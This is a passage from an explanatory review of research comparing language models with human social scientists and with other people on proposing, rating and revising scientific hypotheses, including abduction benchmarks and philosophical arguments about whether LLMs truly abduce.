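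Li and colleagues acknowledge that the key contains associations rather than causes, and that a theory can be valuable even if it disagrees with the key. The key can also misclassify papers and their authors, so a contributor could have a good theory of who studies inequality and still score badly. A paper counted as discussing gender inequality if its title or abstract contained any term on a list that included "patriarchy" but also "gender" and "women and men". A drug trial that reported results for women and men would therefore count. The researchers estimated authors' race from the country where people with their surname were most likely to have been born, which would often fail to identify a Black American called Johnson as Black.

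### Proposing: longer theories and better ratings

The models proposed more elaborate theories than the social scientists did. Before anyone saw the results, a typical AI diagram had about seven causal paths and five latent variables, compared with five paths and two latent variables in a typical human diagram. Latent variables are factors that the data don't record, such as an author's experience of discrimination. The models' written explanations were roughly 270 to 300 words long, compared with 120 to 130 for the social scientists'.

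Raters preferred the AI theories. GPT-5.5 scored all 784 theories, and two professors scored samples of them, without knowing who or what wrote each one. The professors' scores correlated with the model's at 0.82. GPT-5.5 was rating some of its own work, since four of the 25 AI contributors ran on it, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the professors' scores were similar.

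However, the criteria were clarity, causal reasoning, depth, creativity and persuasiveness, none of which requires a theory to make correct predictions. Theories with more causal paths got higher ratings whether a person or a model had written them, but their predictions were no more accurate. Li and colleagues call the complexity partly "ornamental". A reader who picked the theory that seemed most thorough would often pick an AI theory, but the extra detail would not make its predictions better.

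The human theories were much more varied. In embedding space, two human explanations were on average 2.2 times as far apart as two AI explanations. At least 92 percent of the AI explanations fell into a single cluster in every condition, compared with at most 32 percent of the human ones. Part of this gap may reflect writing style, because embeddings pick up style and models tend to write alike. Many of the models also shared a developer, with nine of the 25 from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, and several were the same model on different settings.

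But the same pattern appears in the picks, which involve no prose. When choosing single features for racial inequality, two models shared about 3.8 of their five picks on average, and two people shared about 2.4.

### Predicting: the scores on four tasks

| Task | People, average | Models, average | People, pooled | Models, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.411 | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.475 |
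| Gender, single features | 0.578 | 0.624 | 0.731 | 0.693 |
| Race, interactions | 0.128 | 0.400 | 0.348 | 0.528 |
| Gender, interactions | −0.005 | −0.013 | −0.009 | −0.017 |

On average, individual models did clearly better than individual social scientists on interactions for race and slightly better on single features for gender. The averages were practically equal on the other two tasks.

The large lead on race interactions is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers left the single features out of the analysis that produced the interaction key. The top interaction in the key multiplied social science (1 for yes, 0 for no) by the share of recent academic papers that mentioned inequality, which was roughly 3 to 6 percent in any year. The product is positive for every social science paper and zero for all others, so it would help predict papers on inequality even if the recent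 share made no difference. The second interaction, between social science and news coverage, has the same problem.

The models were better at predicting this analysis's results, but that is weak evidence that they better understand how causes combine. The instructions explained interactions with an equation that included the single features, but the analysis left them out, so contributors who reasoned correctly from the equation may have lost marks. The data are public, so anyone could refit the analysis with the single features included.

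People and models also missed some of the same predictors. Only 18 of the 98 contributors correctly picked women authors as a predictor of papers on racial inequality, and only six picked Asian authors as a predictor of papers on gender inequality. Most looked for racial features to explain papers about race, and gender features to explain papers about gender.

Expertise made little difference. The 17 contributors who had published on racial or gender inequality clearly beat the other people on only one task, interactions for gender, where they scored 0.118 and the rest scored −0.042. One result among several comparisons could easily be chance. The study is also weak evidence about specialists in general, because most of the doctoral students came from fields such as operations management, computing and statistics.

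### Why pooling helped the people more

Li and colleagues pooled each group's predictions by averaging its picks, then scored the average. Pooled human predictions scored higher than pooled AI predictions on single features for race (0.584 versus 0.475). The pooled differences on the other three tasks could be due to chance.

A small example shows why varied errors help. Suppose features A to E are in the answer key and features P to U are not. Each member of a group of three picks three right features and two wrong ones, so each scores 0.6.

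| Group | First member | Second member | Third member | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same picks | A B C P Q | A B C P Q | A B C P Q | 0.60 |
| Different errors | A B C P Q | A B C R S | A B C T U | 0.70 |
| Different errors and different right picks | A B C P Q | C D E R S | A B E T U | 0.84 |

In the first group, P and Q get as many votes as A, B and C, so pooling changes nothing. In the second, each right feature gets three votes and each wrong feature gets one. Members of the third group also know different things, so all five features in the key get at least one vote.

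With this scoring method, the benefit of diversity is a matter of arithmetic. For a group of n contributors, the definitions imply that:

pooled score = average score / √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × similarity)

Similarity is the average agreement between two members' picks, on the same scale from −1 to 1. On single features for race, it was 0.489 among the people and 0.757 among the models. Pooling therefore raised the score from an average of 0.411 to 0.584 for the people, and from 0.416 to 0.475 for the models. Li and colleagues report that more diverse groups gained more from pooling, but the formula guarantees this whenever the average score is above zero.

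The formula also implies that adding more models like these would barely help. Even an unlimited number of them would reach a pooled score of only 0.478, about what two typical people would score together. But diversity can't make up for a lack of knowledge. On interactions for gender, the people's picks varied even more, yet their average and pooled scores were both about zero.

Li and colleagues suggest testing teams of several people and one strong model. Their contributors' answers are public, so someone could pool one model's picks with those of ten people without running a new study. In medicine, the Max Planck researchers found that pooling human and AI diagnoses worked better than using either alone. But pooling existing answers wouldn't show how people and a model affect each other when they talk. The trials with doctors suggest that doctors and a model can start to repeat each other.

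### Revising after the results

After making their predictions, contributors saw the answer key and could revise their theories. Li and colleagues measured revision as the distance between the embeddings of the old and new texts. The models revised 42 percent more than the people, with an average distance of 0.145 compared with 0.102. People who had predicted worse revised more, but how much a model revised had no clear relation to its earlier errors.

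The human pattern is closer to what induction requires, because a theory whose predictions succeeded needs less change than one whose predictions failed. The models' pattern is consistent with a system that writes a new answer whenever someone asks for one. Li and colleagues suggest a similar explanation and warn against calling the models open-minded. Rewording a theory also changes its embedding, even if the content stays the same, so part of the 42 percent may be rewording. The models' new explanations were about 50 words longer than their old ones.

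Nobody had to predict anything with a revised theory, so the study doesn't show which group's revisions were better. Someone who learns that Asian authorship predicts papers on racial inequality, and then adds a path to account for it, has made a new guess in Peirce's sense. The papers in the study date from 2005 to 2021, so a follow-up could have contributors use their revised theories to predict patterns in later papers. The researchers added some analyses after registering their plan, including those of pooling, error-driven revision, and how complexity relates to accuracy and ratings, so these would also be worth repeating on other topics.

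### Tests of one kind of inference at a time

Other researchers have tested models on abduction separately, with mixed results. Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026) built 216 abduction problems and 216 matching deduction problems for *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*. In one abduction problem, everything that was in the bag is white, and these balls are white. If the balls came from the bag, that would explain their colour. Without worked examples, GPT-4 solved 41.7 percent of the abduction problems and 72.2 percent of the deduction problems.

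In half of the abduction problems, the right answer was that neither hypothesis was a good explanation, and GPT-4 never gave it. This resembles the models' tendency not to propose null hypotheses in Bao and colleagues' survey. But Abe and colleagues tested only GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 3 models, and limited each answer to ten tokens (words or parts of words), which left no room for reasoning. Their results are therefore weak evidence about current models.

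*Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of research on abduction in language models, also concludes that doing well on deduction doesn't reliably mean a model will do well on abduction. It calls for more studies that test the kinds of inference under comparable conditions.

Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, gave 160 short stories to eight models and divided them among 120 people. The task was to choose the better of two explanations for each story. In one story, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The better explanation is that his phone rang during a performance, and the other is that he jumped up in front of everyone. The seven reasoning models tended to write more on stories that took people longer, with correlations of 0.23 to 0.55 after controlling for text length.

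People and models also failed on the same stories. People were right 85 percent of the time on stories that at least three-quarters of the models got right, and 49 percent of the time on stories that at least three-quarters got wrong. Guessing would give 50 percent, so a few of the official answers may be doubtful. But if the shared failures are real, a model's second opinion helps least on the problems a person is most likely to get wrong. Arthur tested only the choice between two ready-made explanations, which in Peirce's scheme is closer to induction than to abduction.

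In *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, Xie, Long and colleagues (2026) had models write their own explanations and scored them by the predictions that followed from them. The researchers took a mechanism from a published paper, such as molecules gradually blocking a catalyst, and turned it into a set of equations. They applied the equations to the conditions recorded in a real dataset and gave an agent some of the results, which it analysed to write a hypothesis. A second model, which was given only the hypothesis, then had to predict whether the outcome would rise, fall or stay the same under conditions the agent had not seen.

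| Hypothesis given to the second model | Correct on easy tasks | Correct on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| True mechanism, in words and equations | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| True mechanism, in words only | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| Best agent's hypothesis (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 64.9% | 50.8% |
| True mechanism from a different task | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| None | 16.7% | 16.8% |

Under this scoring, a hypothesis that implies the wrong outcomes gets a low score, however persuasive it is. The best agent scored much higher than an irrelevant mechanism but well below the true one. When Xie and colleagues gave agents a summary of the patterns in the data, accuracy rose by ten percentage points, so some of the difficulty lay in finding the patterns rather than explaining them.

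The figures probably understate what models can do. Agents had only 30 minutes per task, and an agent that gave no valid answer was scored as if it had offered no hypothesis. The researchers also removed the scientific terms that would have let a model use knowledge from its training, although scientists rely on prior knowledge all the time. No people took the test, so nobody knows how a scientist would have done under the same restrictions.

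### Whether language models really abduce

Some philosophers would say that none of these tests measures abduction, because language models can't do it. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that models only appear to abduce, because they learn which words tend to follow which. If someone asks why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model suggests a weak battery because people have often written that. It doesn't check the battery or understand what a battery does. Its answer has the form of an explanation because its training texts contained many explanations.

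They expect models to do well when the best explanation is a common one and to miss unusual ones. They also expect "over-abduction", or offering an explanation when nobody can tell yet what the right one is. GPT-4 never chose "neither", which fits this second expectation well.

Floridi and colleagues consider the objection that models sometimes beat people on reasoning tests. They answer that the training data may have contained similar problems, and that models often fail when someone changes the format. This makes their claim hard to refute, because they can attribute success to imitation and take failure as evidence that models don't reason. People also rely on familiar associations, as the participants in Li and colleagues' study did when they looked only for racial features to explain papers about race.

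The AI researcher Tom Zahavy makes a related argument in his 2026 position paper *LLMs Can't Jump*. According to *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026), he thinks models have mastered induction, by which he means compressing data into patterns, and are rapidly mastering deduction, but cannot generate the axioms from which deduction starts. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026), which agrees with his view, recounts his main example, Einstein's development of general relativity. When Einstein began, no decisive experimental failure of Newton's theory forced him to look for a new one. Zahavy traces the new principle to Einstein imagining how a person in a falling lift would feel, and argues that a model trained on text has no bodily experience to draw on for this.

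One example can show that bodily imagination helped Einstein, but not that every new theory needs it. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tries to make the claim testable by dividing the "jump" into four steps. It tests the first two: dropping the usual answer when the stated conditions rule it out, and finding a correct one instead. Several models could do this, but the experiment gave them the conditions, which Einstein also had to work out.

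The practical reply to both arguments is that scientists can test a hypothesis whatever produced it. Whether KIRA6 inhibits leukaemia cells doesn't depend on how Co-Scientist came to suggest it. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) notes that Zahavy's limit is still debated now that laboratories have confirmed some of Co-Scientist's predictions. Floridi and colleagues partly agree, holding that the process matters for justifying a hypothesis but may not for its content. They recommend using models to suggest explanations that people then check. If abduction means only forming a conjecture worth testing, models already do it, and the dispute is mostly about whether the word also requires understanding.

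The reply works only for hypotheses that somebody proposes. If models tend to miss explanations that few people have written about, testing the explanations they do propose won't reveal the gap. Researchers could look for it by training a model only on texts from before a discovery, giving it the observations that puzzled scientists at the time, and checking whether its proposed explanations include the one that later succeeded.
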